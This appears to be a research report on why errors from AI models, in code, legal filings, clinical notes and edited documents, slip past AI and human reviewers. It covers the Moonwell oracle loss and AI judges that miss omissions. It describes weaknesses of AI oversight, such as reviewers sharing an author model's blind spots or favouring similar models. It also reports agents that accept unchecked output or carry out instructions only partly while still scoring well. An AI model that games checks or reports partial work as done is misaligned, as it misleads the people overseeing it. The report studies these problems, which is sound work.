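Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviewers from different companies. They checked 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the mixed pair may have beaten the Claude pair because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, not because it is a different model. Planted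 errors are also a weak test of shared blind spots, because they aren't the mistakes Claude would make on its own.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, studied mistakes that the models actually made. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 contest-style programming problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of drafts without running any code, and returned either the original or a revised version. Hidden tests determined which solutions were correct.

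| Author of the drafts | Wrong drafts | Fixed by Opus 4.7 | Fixed by GPT-5.5 | Correct drafts | Broken by Opus 4.7 | Broken by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 106 | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 26 | 21 | 83 | 5 | 6 |

Both reviewers fixed most of the errors made by GPT-5.5, the weaker author on these problems, but only 3 of the 10 made by Opus. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a comparison of the same reviewers on errors from a weaker and a stronger model, and the result fits the claim that a stronger model's errors are harder to catch. The evidence is slight because Opus made only ten errors. The problems Opus got wrong were probably the hardest, so a reviewer might have seen that a draft was wrong but been unable to write a correct one.

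The other columns show that a weaker reviewer can make code worse. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Opus's correct solutions, and the share of Opus's solutions that passed fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. As the models that write code improve, an AI reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more correct code to break, so a team may do better to have the reviewer comment on code than rewrite it.

### Whether models' errors grow more alike

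Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for that. Error consistency, a measure from research on image recognition, does this as follows:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If each gets 90% of questions right and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, then k = (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

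For two models with the same error rate e, the formula implies that the second also gets wrong a share k + (1 − k)e of the questions the first gets wrong. At an error rate of 10%, that share is 10% if the errors are independent and 55% if k = 0.5. Making both models more accurate hardly lowers it, since it can't fall below k. If a reviewer had to rely on its own answer to judge the author's, its similarity to the author would limit the share of errors it caught, however capable it became.

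Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined the measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for the probability each model gives to every option. They applied it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, sorted the models into five bands by accuracy, and measured how similar each model was to other developers' models in the same band. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

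They also had nine models judge free-form answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct, but only 67% of answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was more accurate. So a team that picks a reviewer from a different company may still get one that is lenient towards its coding agent's habits.

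Fewer errors can get through in total even as models' errors become more similar. In an invented example, suppose two models' error rates fall from 20% to 5% while k, the similarity of their errors, rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The share of the author's errors that the reviewer also gets wrong rises from 44% to about 53%, but the share of all questions that both get wrong falls from 8.8% to 2.6%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) later found the same pattern with more models. Across three datasets, the largest covering 349 models, pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer, and pairs of accurate models did so more often. According to Song's summary, when two models on one leaderboard both erred, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. One pair with no publicly known connection did so on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong.

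Both studies predate the 2026 models and rely mainly on questions with a fixed set of answers. In code review, a model can also test its assumptions by running the code. If a patch crashes on an empty tuple, a reviewer that tries one will see the error whatever it expected, so shared mistakes should matter less when reviewers run code than when they only read it. But the reviewer has to think of trying an empty tuple, and a model similar to the one that wrote the patch may not.

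## Production failures linked to AI-assisted changes: Moonwell and Amazon

On 15 February 2026, a faulty change to Moonwell went live after passing AI review, human review and a vote. Moonwell is a lending protocol, a set of programs on a blockchain that lets people borrow one cryptocurrency by putting up another as collateral. Its code and transactions are public, so outsiders soon traced the resulting loss to a specific pull request.

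### A price of $1.12

A lending protocol values its borrowers' collateral using prices from an oracle, a program that supplies outside data to a blockchain. If the collateral's value falls too close to the size of the loan, anyone may repay some of the debt and take collateral in return. This is called liquidation, and bots compete to do it.

The faulty price was for cbETH, a Coinbase token that represents ether its owner has locked up to earn rewards. Because the rewards accumulate, one cbETH is worth about 1.12 ether. Getting its price in dollars takes one multiplication:

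1.12 ether per cbETH × about $1,960 per ether = about $2,200 per cbETH

Moonwell's oracle left out the second number. It reported a price of about $1.12 instead of the intended price of roughly $2,200, according to the company's post-mortem, as quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*.

Bots could now repay about a dollar of debt and receive one cbETH, worth $2,200. They took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million at the intended price. A borrower who had put up one cbETH for a $1,500 loan would lose the cbETH but keep the $1,500, and end up $700 poorer. Moonwell would have a loan of almost $1,500 with no collateral, which lenders call bad debt. Other users put up a little collateral and borrowed cbETH at the false price.

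Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous account on a site that covers cryptocurrency losses, puts the bad debt at $1,779,045, of which $1.03 million was in cbETH. This is the protocol's loss and excludes borrowers' own losses. The Cryptonomist (2026) reports 181 affected users and a proposal, subject to a vote, to repay them from treasury funds and future fees.

Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, noticed the wrong price within four minutes and cut the cbETH borrowing limit to almost nothing. Liquidations continued because correcting the oracle required five days of voting and waiting. The faulty change presumably went through the same delay, in which case anyone could have inspected it for days before it took effect.

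### Why the reviewers missed it

A core contributor to Moonwell submitted the change as pull request 578. It was meant to extend a routine upgrade to the protocol's remaining markets, so that Moonwell could collect some of the profit that traders make by acting first on new prices. Rekt reports that GitHub's Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. The change then passed human review, and 99.1% of votes cast on the proposal were in favour.

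The error was in the units. A program stores a ratio and a dollar price as plain numbers, so nothing stops it from using one in place of the other. The feed was real and gave the right ratio for the right token. A single feed is enough for ether because it already reports dollars, so a cbETH market with a single feed would probably have looked like its neighbours. The mistake may have been a wrong oracle address, which would be even harder to see than a missing multiplication. Mikko Ohtamaa, of the company Trading Strategy, later asked Claude which oracle address in the pull request was incorrect. An address is a long string of characters that doesn't show whether the number it leads to is in ether or dollars.

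According to Rekt, one of Claude's edits was a test that the price was above zero, to catch negative prices. The test would have passed at $1.12. The missing check was a comparison with an independent market price, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
assert price > 0                          # passes at 1.12
assert 0.9 < price / market_price < 1.1   # fails at 1.12
```

Ohtamaa told critics that an automated integration test, which runs the parts of a system together, catches this kind of error whoever wrote the code. He said Moonwell had tests, but "no test case for price sanity". The upgrade was not supposed to change cbETH's price, so a simpler test, using no outside data, could have compared the price before and after the upgrade and failed if the two differed by much.

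Rekt suggests that a person who saw an output of $1.12 might have sensed that something was wrong, and that an AI would not. But people did review the change, and they missed the error too. It was subtle in the diff, and they may have read the settings without looking at the resulting price, which was obviously wrong.

### What links the error to an AI model

The main evidence that AI helped write the setting is the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6" in the pull request's commit message, as described in press accounts of the public repository. The passages Protos quotes from Moonwell's post-mortem explain the wrong price but don't identify who wrote the setting, and Rekt reports that Moonwell declined to comment.

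A co-author line shows that a model contributed to a commit, but not which code it wrote. Rekt lists Claude's contributions as the zero-price test, another fix to how the code validated numbers, a way to avoid deploying the same oracle twice, and the removal of an unused import. The faulty price setting isn't on the list, but Rekt still concludes that "the AI made the error", which its evidence doesn't establish. Claude quite possibly wrote the setting, but a person may have written it or copied it from elsewhere, and Claude may only have failed to notice the error.

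The tidy edits on Rekt's list could have reassured reviewers, which would fit the argument about clean style, but no reviewer says so in any of the accounts.

Claims that AI caused the Moonwell loss became firmer as the story spread. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* says only that an AI tool had at least partly developed the code. It adds that the security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened his criticism, noting that even senior developers could have made the mistake. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, presents AI as the cause in its title. Its summary, which the OECD marks as AI-generated, states that Claude "co-authored faulty code for a price oracle". Anyone counting incidents from such a database would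 record this one as an AI error without seeing how little is known about who wrote the faulty setting.

Ohtamaa's question to Claude is also inconclusive, because his prompt told the model that an oracle address was wrong and had distorted the price. Even a correct answer would show only that Claude could explain the error once someone pointed it out. The models in KatanaLarp's test could also explain failures they had left out of their own reviews, once these were pointed out.

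### Amazon's outages

Amazon's code is private, so outsiders can't examine the changes behind its failures in the same way. In early March 2026, after major outages at its online shop, the company called a large group of engineers to a meeting. According to Futurism, citing the Financial Times, Amazon's leaders noted that "gen-AI assisted changes" may have been a "contributing factor". Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told the engineers that the site's availability "has not been good recently".

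Treadwell's remark confirms that there were outages. AI's role in them is a suspicion, though it came from people inside the company who could presumably see the incident records. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so its managers had little to gain by blaming them. But "may" and "contributing" leave open how many of the outages involved AI-assisted changes and whether those changes would have failed if people had written them. Futurism's account includes no response from Amazon and no description of the errors.

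Amazon then required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. This makes sense if the errors were ones that experienced people recognise and beginners miss. It also suggests that some AI-assisted changes had been reaching customers without a senior engineer reading them. If so, the outages are evidence of thin review, and the errors may have been quite easy to see.

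The rule could also fail because senior engineers would have to read more changes, most of them probably correct, and people tend to miss rare errors under those conditions. A senior reader might not have caught Moonwell's error either, since experienced reviewers can miss a wrong unit that shows up only when the code runs. An automatic comparison of prices would have caught it without taking up anyone's time.

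### A survey of technology leaders

New Relic, which sells software for monitoring applications, surveyed leaders at US technology companies about AI-written code, and Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* summarises the results. The leaders rated AI code above their own staff's code, praising its clean structure, consistent style and few obvious bugs at submission. They also reported that production incidents had risen over the past year. A large majority of the organisations had at least one production failure tied to AI code in the previous six months, and about three in ten had new security vulnerabilities.

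This result is roughly what one would expect if the remaining errors were harder to see. But it comes from a vendor's opinion survey, and Help Net Security doesn't report how many people responded or how New Relic chose them. The survey also found near-unanimous support for monitoring AI code in production, which gives companies a reason to buy New Relic's product.

The answers also have a simpler explanation. Most teams said they often ship AI code without checking it line by line, so even an obvious error can go unnoticed, and leaders who praise the code at submission may be describing code that few people have read. Code can read well and still fail when it runs, so the high rating doesn't conflict with the later failures.

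A majority with at least one failure is also less alarming than it sounds. If a company ships 1,000 AI-assisted changes in six months and each has a one in 500 chance of causing a failure, its chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The chance would be the same for 1,000 human-written changes with the same failure rate.

New Relic reports nearly twice as many serious runtime failures from AI code as from peer-reviewed human code. If much of the AI code was released without anyone reading it, the missing review, rather than AI authorship, may explain the gap.

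Site reliability and DevOps engineers, who keep software running, reported spending up to a third of their working week sorting and repairing AI code that had reached production unchecked. The estimate is at least first-hand, but it measures only the time lost to errors, which may have been subtle or may have been missed because nobody read the code.

### How much an incident can show

At Moonwell, an error passed an AI reviewer, human reviewers and a vote. According to the available accounts, each of those steps relied on the written change, and the only test they describe that read the price was too easy to pass. The missing comparison would catch the same mistake from any author, so the case is useful to other teams whether or not Claude wrote the setting.

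The incident record can't show how often such errors get through, because that would require knowing how many AI-assisted changes went live without trouble, and nobody writes post-mortems about those. It also overrepresents obvious and costly failures. Moonwell's wrong price triggered liquidations at once, whereas a billing program that treats a damaged file as empty without reporting an error might never appear in an incident database.

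Nor can one incident show whether people do better. Moonwell had three other large failures within a year:

| Date | Cause | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | Oracle prices differed from exchange prices during a market crash | $1.7 million in bad debt |
| 4 November 2025 | A hack of another protocol, Balancer, distorted a token's price | $3.7 million in bad debt |
| 15 February 2026 | The oracle reported a ratio as a dollar price | $1.78 million in bad debt |
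| August 2026 | An attacker manipulated the price of a token that served as collateral | Almost $9 million drained |

Protos describes the first two incidents without mentioning AI, and the August figure comes from Harrison (2026), in *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*. The February failure drew attention because of Claude, but it was the second smallest of the four. The causes differ too much to use the table to compare human and AI code, but it does show that Moonwell was losing money through bad prices before anyone reported that an AI model had played a part in the losses.

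Even a complete list of incidents would need the right denominator. Let a be the share of all changes that are AI-assisted and s the share of incidents that involve one. Then:

failure rate of AI-assisted changes ÷ failure rate of other changes = [s ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ [a ÷ (1 − a)]

If AI-assisted changes make up 80% of all changes and two-thirds of the incidents, their failure rate is 2 ÷ 4, or half, that of other changes, even though they are involved in most incidents. As agents write more of the code, AI will appear in more post-mortems even if its changes don't become more likely to fail.

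Volume matters for individual developers too. Protos reports that people pointed to over 1,000 commits in a week on the GitHub profile of the contributor behind pull request 578. At that pace, a developer has very little time to check each commit.

Amazon may be better able than outsiders to calculate the ratio, since its sign-off rule requires engineers to identify their AI-assisted changes. But the rule also adds an extra review by senior engineers, so a lower failure rate afterwards could be due to that review as much as to the model's work.

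## False citations, omissions and silent changes in documents

Moonwell's risk manager noticed the wrong price within four minutes because the faulty code was live. Court filings and clinical notes aren't executed like code, so people usually discover an error in one only if they check for it. How hard the error is to find depends partly on its kind. An error of commission is something false in the output, such as a court case that doesn't exist, and a reader can find it by comparing the output with its source. An error of omission is something needed that the output leaves out, such as a patient's allergy, so the reader has to know what should have been there.

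### Invented court cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an early American example, a court sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that did not exist. Williams's *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that a database of AI hallucinations in legal matters now lists over 2,293 incidents. The abstract gives a lower figure of more than 1,500 cases, perhaps because one case can involve several incidents or because that count is older.

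An invented case is about the easiest error of commission to check, because a lawyer can type its name into a legal database. Williams describes citation checking as a defined task with adequate software support. Yet in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer at a firm whose written policy required independent verification of AI output filed documents containing hallucinations. Williams blames the policy for not saying how much verification the tool and task required. For an invented case, it seems likelier that nobody looked it up, though Williams's explanation would be a good one for a subtle misreading of a judgment.

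An invented citation is subtle to someone who only reads the filing, because a made-up case name looks like a real one, but obvious to anyone who looks it up. The incident count is therefore probably a better measure of how often people skip the lookup than of how hard AI mistakes are to spot.

As with production failures, the count includes only the incidents that someone caught, and it depends on how much people use AI. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which a detector flagged roughly 1% of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. Incidents could therefore have multiplied even if the tools invented cases no more often than before.

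### Invented references in research papers

Peer reviewers have missed invented sources too. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. The estimate can't be certain about the cause, because a careless author can also garble a real reference so badly that nobody can find it.

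Reviewers may have missed these references because they checked only a few. Suppose a paper lists 50 references, two of them invented, and a reviewer looks up five at random. The chance of picking at least one invented reference is 1 − (45/50 × 44/49), or about 19%. Looking up 20 raises it to about 64%. Only a full check is reliable, and few reviewers will spend an hour on one when nearly every reference in nearly every paper is real. A program that searches for each title would do the check better.

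Reviewers' workload probably also contributes. According to Naito, authors who adopted language models increased their preprint output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. Naito also cites a study of patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. Once promoted, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. If conference reviewers respond to time pressure in the same way, they will miss more false references even if the references are no harder to spot.

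### From invented sources to misused ones

Legal documents can also misquote real sources or misstate rulings. These errors take longer to check than invented cases because the reviewer has to open the source and understand it. If lawyers or their tools start looking up every citation, invented cases should become rarer and misused ones should make up more of the remaining errors. New York's courts adopted a model rule in 2026 that requires people who file AI-assisted documents to "independently ensure" that the documents contain no fabricated cases. The easiest way to comply is to look up each case name, which would not catch a misstated ruling.

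Some indirect evidence supports such a shift. Williams cites one study in which general-purpose language models incorrectly answered 58–82% of questions about case law, and another in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17–33%. The commercial tools search collections of real legal documents, so more of their mistakes probably involve real sources that don't support the answer. But the two studies used different questions, and Williams warns that the methods of such studies differ too much for comparison. He adds that the studies don't measure how serious the errors are or how easily people notice them.

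Sorting the logged incidents by type and year also wouldn't show whether misused sources are replacing invented ones, because a judge or opposing lawyer is much more likely to notice a case that doesn't exist than a real one that the filing slightly misstates. A better test would check a random sample of filings from each year to see whether the sources exist, the quotations are accurate and the sources support the points they are cited for. Without that data, such a shift is plausible but unproven.

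Omissions are harder still to check. A filing may leave out a controlling authority, a ruling that the court has to follow, and Williams mentions a New York judge who sees this as a major problem with AI-generated filings. Someone who knows the area well notices when the leading case is missing, as the judge did, and the opposing lawyer has a good reason to look for it. Williams therefore goes too far when he argues that reviewing the output can't reveal such a gap "even in principle" because the only way to find it is to redo the research. His argument is much stronger for people who represent themselves, who usually don't know which case is missing.

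The evidence on legal filings and research papers shows that people miss errors a simple lookup would catch. It doesn't support the claim that subtle errors are becoming a larger share of the remaining errors.

### What clinical notes leave out

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three human audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in such notes. In a companion study, they tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The largest group of errors was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication.

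Some serious errors were additions rather than omissions. For some telephone consultations, two of the three scribes recorded a physical examination that can't have taken place, because they had turned what the patient said into findings. The doctor who took the call could easily spot this, but a colleague reading the note a year later would probably believe the examination had happened.

Error rates depend heavily on how researchers count errors. In the census, a verification panel confirmed 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and 24.6% of suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. Many of the rejected omissions may have been reasonable cuts, since a good note leaves out most of a conversation, but Fox and colleagues think their method probably undercounts omissions. They also mention a five-country study by Bergman and colleagues (2026) that measures how much of a published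 error rate comes from the method used to find the errors. A lower error rate in a newer audit would therefore show that scribes had improved only if both audits counted errors the same way.

Clinicians leave things out too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes that clinicians had written for research collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in the larger collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. The comparison is stricter than clinical practice because it counts omissions that a doctor might sensibly make. Still, a high share of omissions among AI errors doesn't necessarily mean that they differ from human errors.

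### Why AI reviewers overlook omissions

Companies that deploy AI scribes often use an AI judge, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. The judge can catch a wrong dose by comparing the number in the note with the transcript, but if the note leaves out an allergy, it contains no incorrect sentence to check.

Language models may find it particularly hard to notice missing text, because they work by giving weight to the pieces of text that matter for their answer, and a deleted sentence leaves nothing to give weight to. Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this with AbsenceBench, in which models compare an original document with an edited one. The models' F1 scores, which penalise both missed changes and false alarms, were 86% to 99.5% on insertions but fell by an average of 56.9% on omissions. Much of the loss disappeared when the researchers put a placeholder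 where the text had been, but nobody can do that for a real clinical note without already knowing where the gap is.

Fox and colleagues built a test with known omissions. They listed the facts that each transcript established and corrected a reference note until it contained them. Then they removed one fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, from some copies of the note and added or altered a statement in others. The main test set has 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered statement, and 112 correct notes.

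Eight versions of an AI judge then reviewed the notes. The versions differed in whether the judge had to look for missing information as well as unsupported statements, whether it gave a verdict or a score out of ten, and whether the researchers asked it once or eight times. The main measure compares each flawed note with the correct note it came from:

paired score = (pairs in which the flawed note scored lower + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs

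A judge that guesses scores 50%. This test is easier than real review because a real reviewer never has the correct note for comparison, so the table also gives the share of notes each judge flagged when it saw only one note. The table covers three of the eight versions and the two methods that worked best.

| AI judge | Paired score, omissions | Paired score, added or altered content | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged |
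|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for unsupported statements; one verdict | 50.0% | 87.5% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Also looks for missing information; eight verdicts | 59.1% | 86.9% | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Also looks for missing information; eight scores | 63.4% | 93.9% | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Lists the facts, then checks each one separately | 79.5% | 66.1% | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Lists and checks the facts in a single call | 67.0% | 97.8% | 36.9% | 6.2% |

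The judges found most of the added or altered content but did little better than chance on omissions. Asking the judge eight times helped slightly. Telling the judge to look for missing information made it flag many more notes, including nearly a third of the correct ones. An automatic search for better prompts produced no improvement that carried over to new notes.

Changing the judge's task helped. In the first of the two better methods, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. After an audit of the list, the judge decides for each fact whether the note contains it. The judge can then search the note for something specific, such as the clindamycin allergy, instead of asking whether anything is missing. On a set of notes held back for testing, a judge that gave one overall score had a paired score of 57% on omissions. Giving the judge the list raised the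 score only to 63%, while also requiring a separate answer for each fact on the list raised it to 79%.

How the system combines those answers also matters. A typical note had about 38 facts to check, so one missing allergy barely changes the average. Correct notes contained 95.3% of the facts and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, a difference too small for a useful threshold. Flagging any note that lacked a fact rated critical caught 2.7 times as many omissions as a threshold on the average, with the same number of false alarms.

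The single-call method caught more omissions than checking each fact separately and cost about a tenth as much, at under five cents a note. But it returns only a score, so a doctor would have to reread the whole note to find out what was wrong, while the separate checks show which fact is missing.

Neither method comes close to solving the problem. Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. At the rates in the table, the single call would flag about 74 of them, along with about 50 of the 800 complete notes, and 126 incomplete notes would pass. The single call flagged only 4 of the 57 notes where the missing fact was still stated elsewhere in the note. For example, a note may leave out an examination result but refer to it in the diagnosis. A doctor would probably have trouble spotting these omissions too, because the notes read normally.

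There are reasons to be careful with these results. Fox works for Composo, which uses an AI judge of this kind in its own evaluations. The method that checks facts one at a time closely resembles how the researchers built the test, which may favour it. They respond that a cruder method, which also lists and checks facts but uses different prompts, ranked the notes about as well. A doctor reviewed ten disagreements without knowing which judge had given which answer and sided with the fact-checking method every time, but that doctor co-wrote the study. The eight basic judges also could not reason before answering. Allowing reasoning raised the paired score on omissions from 57% to 67%, but it also raised the score for added content, so the gap remained. On notes from real scribes, the single-call method worked only after the researchers reset its threshold.

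### Whether people overlook omissions too

The limited evidence doesn't show that people find omissions especially hard to spot, even though an omission should leave them nothing to notice. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients containing planted errors. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. In Anderson's spreadsheet experiment, people did much better than checking software on a formula that left out a variable.

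People may do relatively well because they expect certain things in a document. A doctor who reads a note about a new antibiotic expects to see allergies mentioned, and an accountant expects tax in an invoice total. These expectations should help most with things that belong in every document of a given type, and least with something the patient mentioned only once. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study still missed most of the errors of both kinds. Messages to patients also differ from consultation notes, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how people would do on notes.

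The clinical studies show that doctors and AI judges miss errors, but they don't compare older scribes with newer ones, so they can't show whether the mix of errors has shifted as scribes improved. AI judges could also shift the mix themselves. On a separate set of medical texts with errors labelled by doctors, one of the AI judges caught 51% of the false statements with 10% false alarms. In the main test, the same judge flagged only 8% of the notes with omissions. Suppose these rates apply to a clinic that has 100 notes with a false statement and 100 with an omission. The judge would miss about 49 false statements and 92 omissions, so omissions would rise from 50% of the errors before the check to 65% of those left after it, even though the scribe hasn't changed.

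### Documents that agents edit many times

When an agent edits a document, it can also damage parts that nobody asked it to change. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this damage for 19 models and 52 types of document, including accounts, recipes, subtitles, sheet music and Python code. The researchers used real documents they had found online, most of them a few pages long.

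The researchers used edits that can be undone, so they didn't have to write a correct answer for every task. In one task, the model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense. A new session then has to merge the files back together in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. They repeated this with different edits until the document had been through ten round trips, or 20 edits, and nobody corrected anything along the way.

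A separate program for each type of document compared the result with the original and scored it out of 100. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score considerably, while writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g does not affect it. Laban and colleagues count a round trip as a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points.

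The table gives results for nine of the models. The last two columns show average losses per run of 20 edits, and the final column is calculated from Laban and colleagues' figures. The losses add up to slightly more than the fall in the score because later edits sometimes repaired earlier damage.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure | Points lost in critical failures | Points lost in smaller errors |
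|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% | 89.6 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 80% | 49.8 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 72% | 51.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 69% | 38.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 | 61% | 32.7 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% | 26.4 | 6.3 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 92.2 | 66.0 | 53% | 33.4 | 5.2 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% | 26.6 | 4.3 |
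| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% | 19.2 | 3.0 |

Newer models did much less damage, but the three best still lost about a quarter of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, stayed above 98 points in only 11 of the 52 document types. Python was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly.

Most of the damage came from a few bad round trips. In the others, the models often returned the document almost unchanged. Someone who checked the first few edits from Gemini 3.1 Pro and found nothing wrong could easily stop checking carefully and miss a later edit that ruins the file.

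### Whether stronger models make fewer but larger errors

Stronger models had critical failures in fewer runs, and those failures came later. Laban and colleagues don't give each model's average loss per failure, but dividing the points lost in critical failures by the share of runs that had one gives the average loss per affected run. This was about 93 points for GPT-4o, 63 for GPT-4.1, 54 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 48 for GPT-5.4. These figures are evidence against the idea that stronger models make fewer but larger errors, but they aren't conclusive, because an affected run can contain several failures, and stronger models may have had fewer failures per affected run, each just as large.

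Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, the loss from critical failures fell by 47%, while the loss from smaller errors fell by only 18%. This doesn't show that the remaining errors are harder to notice, because the amount of damage an error does doesn't determine how easy it is to see. For example, a recipe with the wrong amount of butter can lose many points and still read perfectly well.

Laban and colleagues give more direct evidence on the mix of errors, because they separate deleted content from corrupted content, which is present but wrong. Their programs count the elements in each document, such as the entries in a set of accounts. If the original has 100 entries, 90 come back and the score is 70, they attribute 10 of the lost points to deletion and 20 to corruption. Deletion accounted for 70–73% of the damage from GPT-4o and the small GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% of the damage from Claude 4.6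 Opus and Sonnet. The researchers suggest that deletion is easier to notice because it shortens the document, while corruption takes a careful review to find.

On that assumption, the result supports the claim that subtle errors make up a larger share of the damage, but not the claim that they become more numerous. GPT-4o lost about 85 points, of which corruption would account for roughly 23 to 26. Claude 4.6 Opus lost about 27 points, of which corruption would account for roughly 20 or 21. Corruption's share of the damage more than doubled, while the amount of corruption stayed about the same or fell slightly. These figures are approximate because the comparison of deletion and corruption covers only 38 of the 52 types of document.

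The method may also exaggerate the shift. If a model drops ten entries and invents ten others, the number of entries stays the same, so all of the damage counts as corruption. When the researchers instead labelled individual failures by type, deletion's share ranged from 43% for GPT-4o to 28% for Claude 4.6 Opus, a much weaker trend in the same direction.

No people reviewed the documents, so the assumption that corruption is harder to notice has not been tested on human readers. A test with an AI reader gives it some support. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare original and edited documents and rate how similar their meaning was. Its ratings agreed only moderately with the programs' scores, and agreed less when the two documents were about the same length. It tended to give high ratings to damaged documents that still looked like the original.

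Deletion is the easier error to notice in an edited document, because a reviewer can count entries or compare totals against the earlier version without understanding the accounts. It is the harder error to notice in clinical notes, which a reviewer can only check against the whole conversation. How visible an error is therefore depends less on whether it is an omission than on what the reviewer can compare the document with.

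### How far the results apply to real work

Laban and colleagues' test is harsher in some ways than much ordinary use. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 points on documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9 on documents of about 10,000 tokens. In a smaller test, it scored about 20 points lower when the edits varied than when the same edit was repeated. Someone who asks for two changes to a short report should see far less damage than the headline figure of 25%.

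Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published after the paper drew attention, describes the benchmark as a stress test. It says commercial products can limit the damage by checking their own output and using specialised tools. All three researchers work at Microsoft, which sells such products. In the paper, four GPT models scored an average of six points lower when given tools for editing files and running code, but Microsoft notes that this was a simplified setup.

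The scores may also be too high. A separate model checked a sample of the edits and found that about one in six carried out only part of the instruction. A partial edit is easier to undo, so a model can score well without completing the task.

*DocOps* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on documents, reports similar damage in office files. Agents often made "locally plausible edits" but lost track of the document as a whole. The most common problem was agents accepting output that looked right without checking that it worked. Agents also broke formulas, validation rules and other parts of a file's structure.

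Suppose a budget cell contains the formula `=SUM(B2:B9)` and displays 4,310. An agent rewriting the sheet may replace the formula with the number 4,310. The budget looks the same, and every figure in it is correct. The total becomes wrong only when someone changes one of the eight amounts, perhaps weeks after the review, and that person may well blame their own change.

A reviewer who reads the page can't see this error, but a program that lists the formulas before and after the edit would find it. Comparing the document before and after would also catch much of the damage in Laban and colleagues' test. Splitting a set of accounts by type of expense shouldn't change the number of entries or their total, so a team can have a script compare both before anyone reads the result. The script would still miss the error if an agent swapped the amounts of two entries.

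## Whether strong models fail on what people find hard or in alien ways

A script can compare a document's totals before and after an edit, but new work has no earlier version to compare with. Reviewers of new work rarely have time to check every part equally closely, so they have to guess where the errors are. Most would probably start with the parts they would have found hard to do themselves.

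If a model fails mostly on what people find hard, a reviewer can skim the routine parts of a patch and concentrate on the tricky ones. This strategy is unreliable if the model makes alien errors, which are failures on things people find easy, or of a kind that people do not make. Any easy step could then be wrong, and a reviewer who skims it will miss an error they would have spotted on a closer look.

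### Measuring human-difficulty alignment

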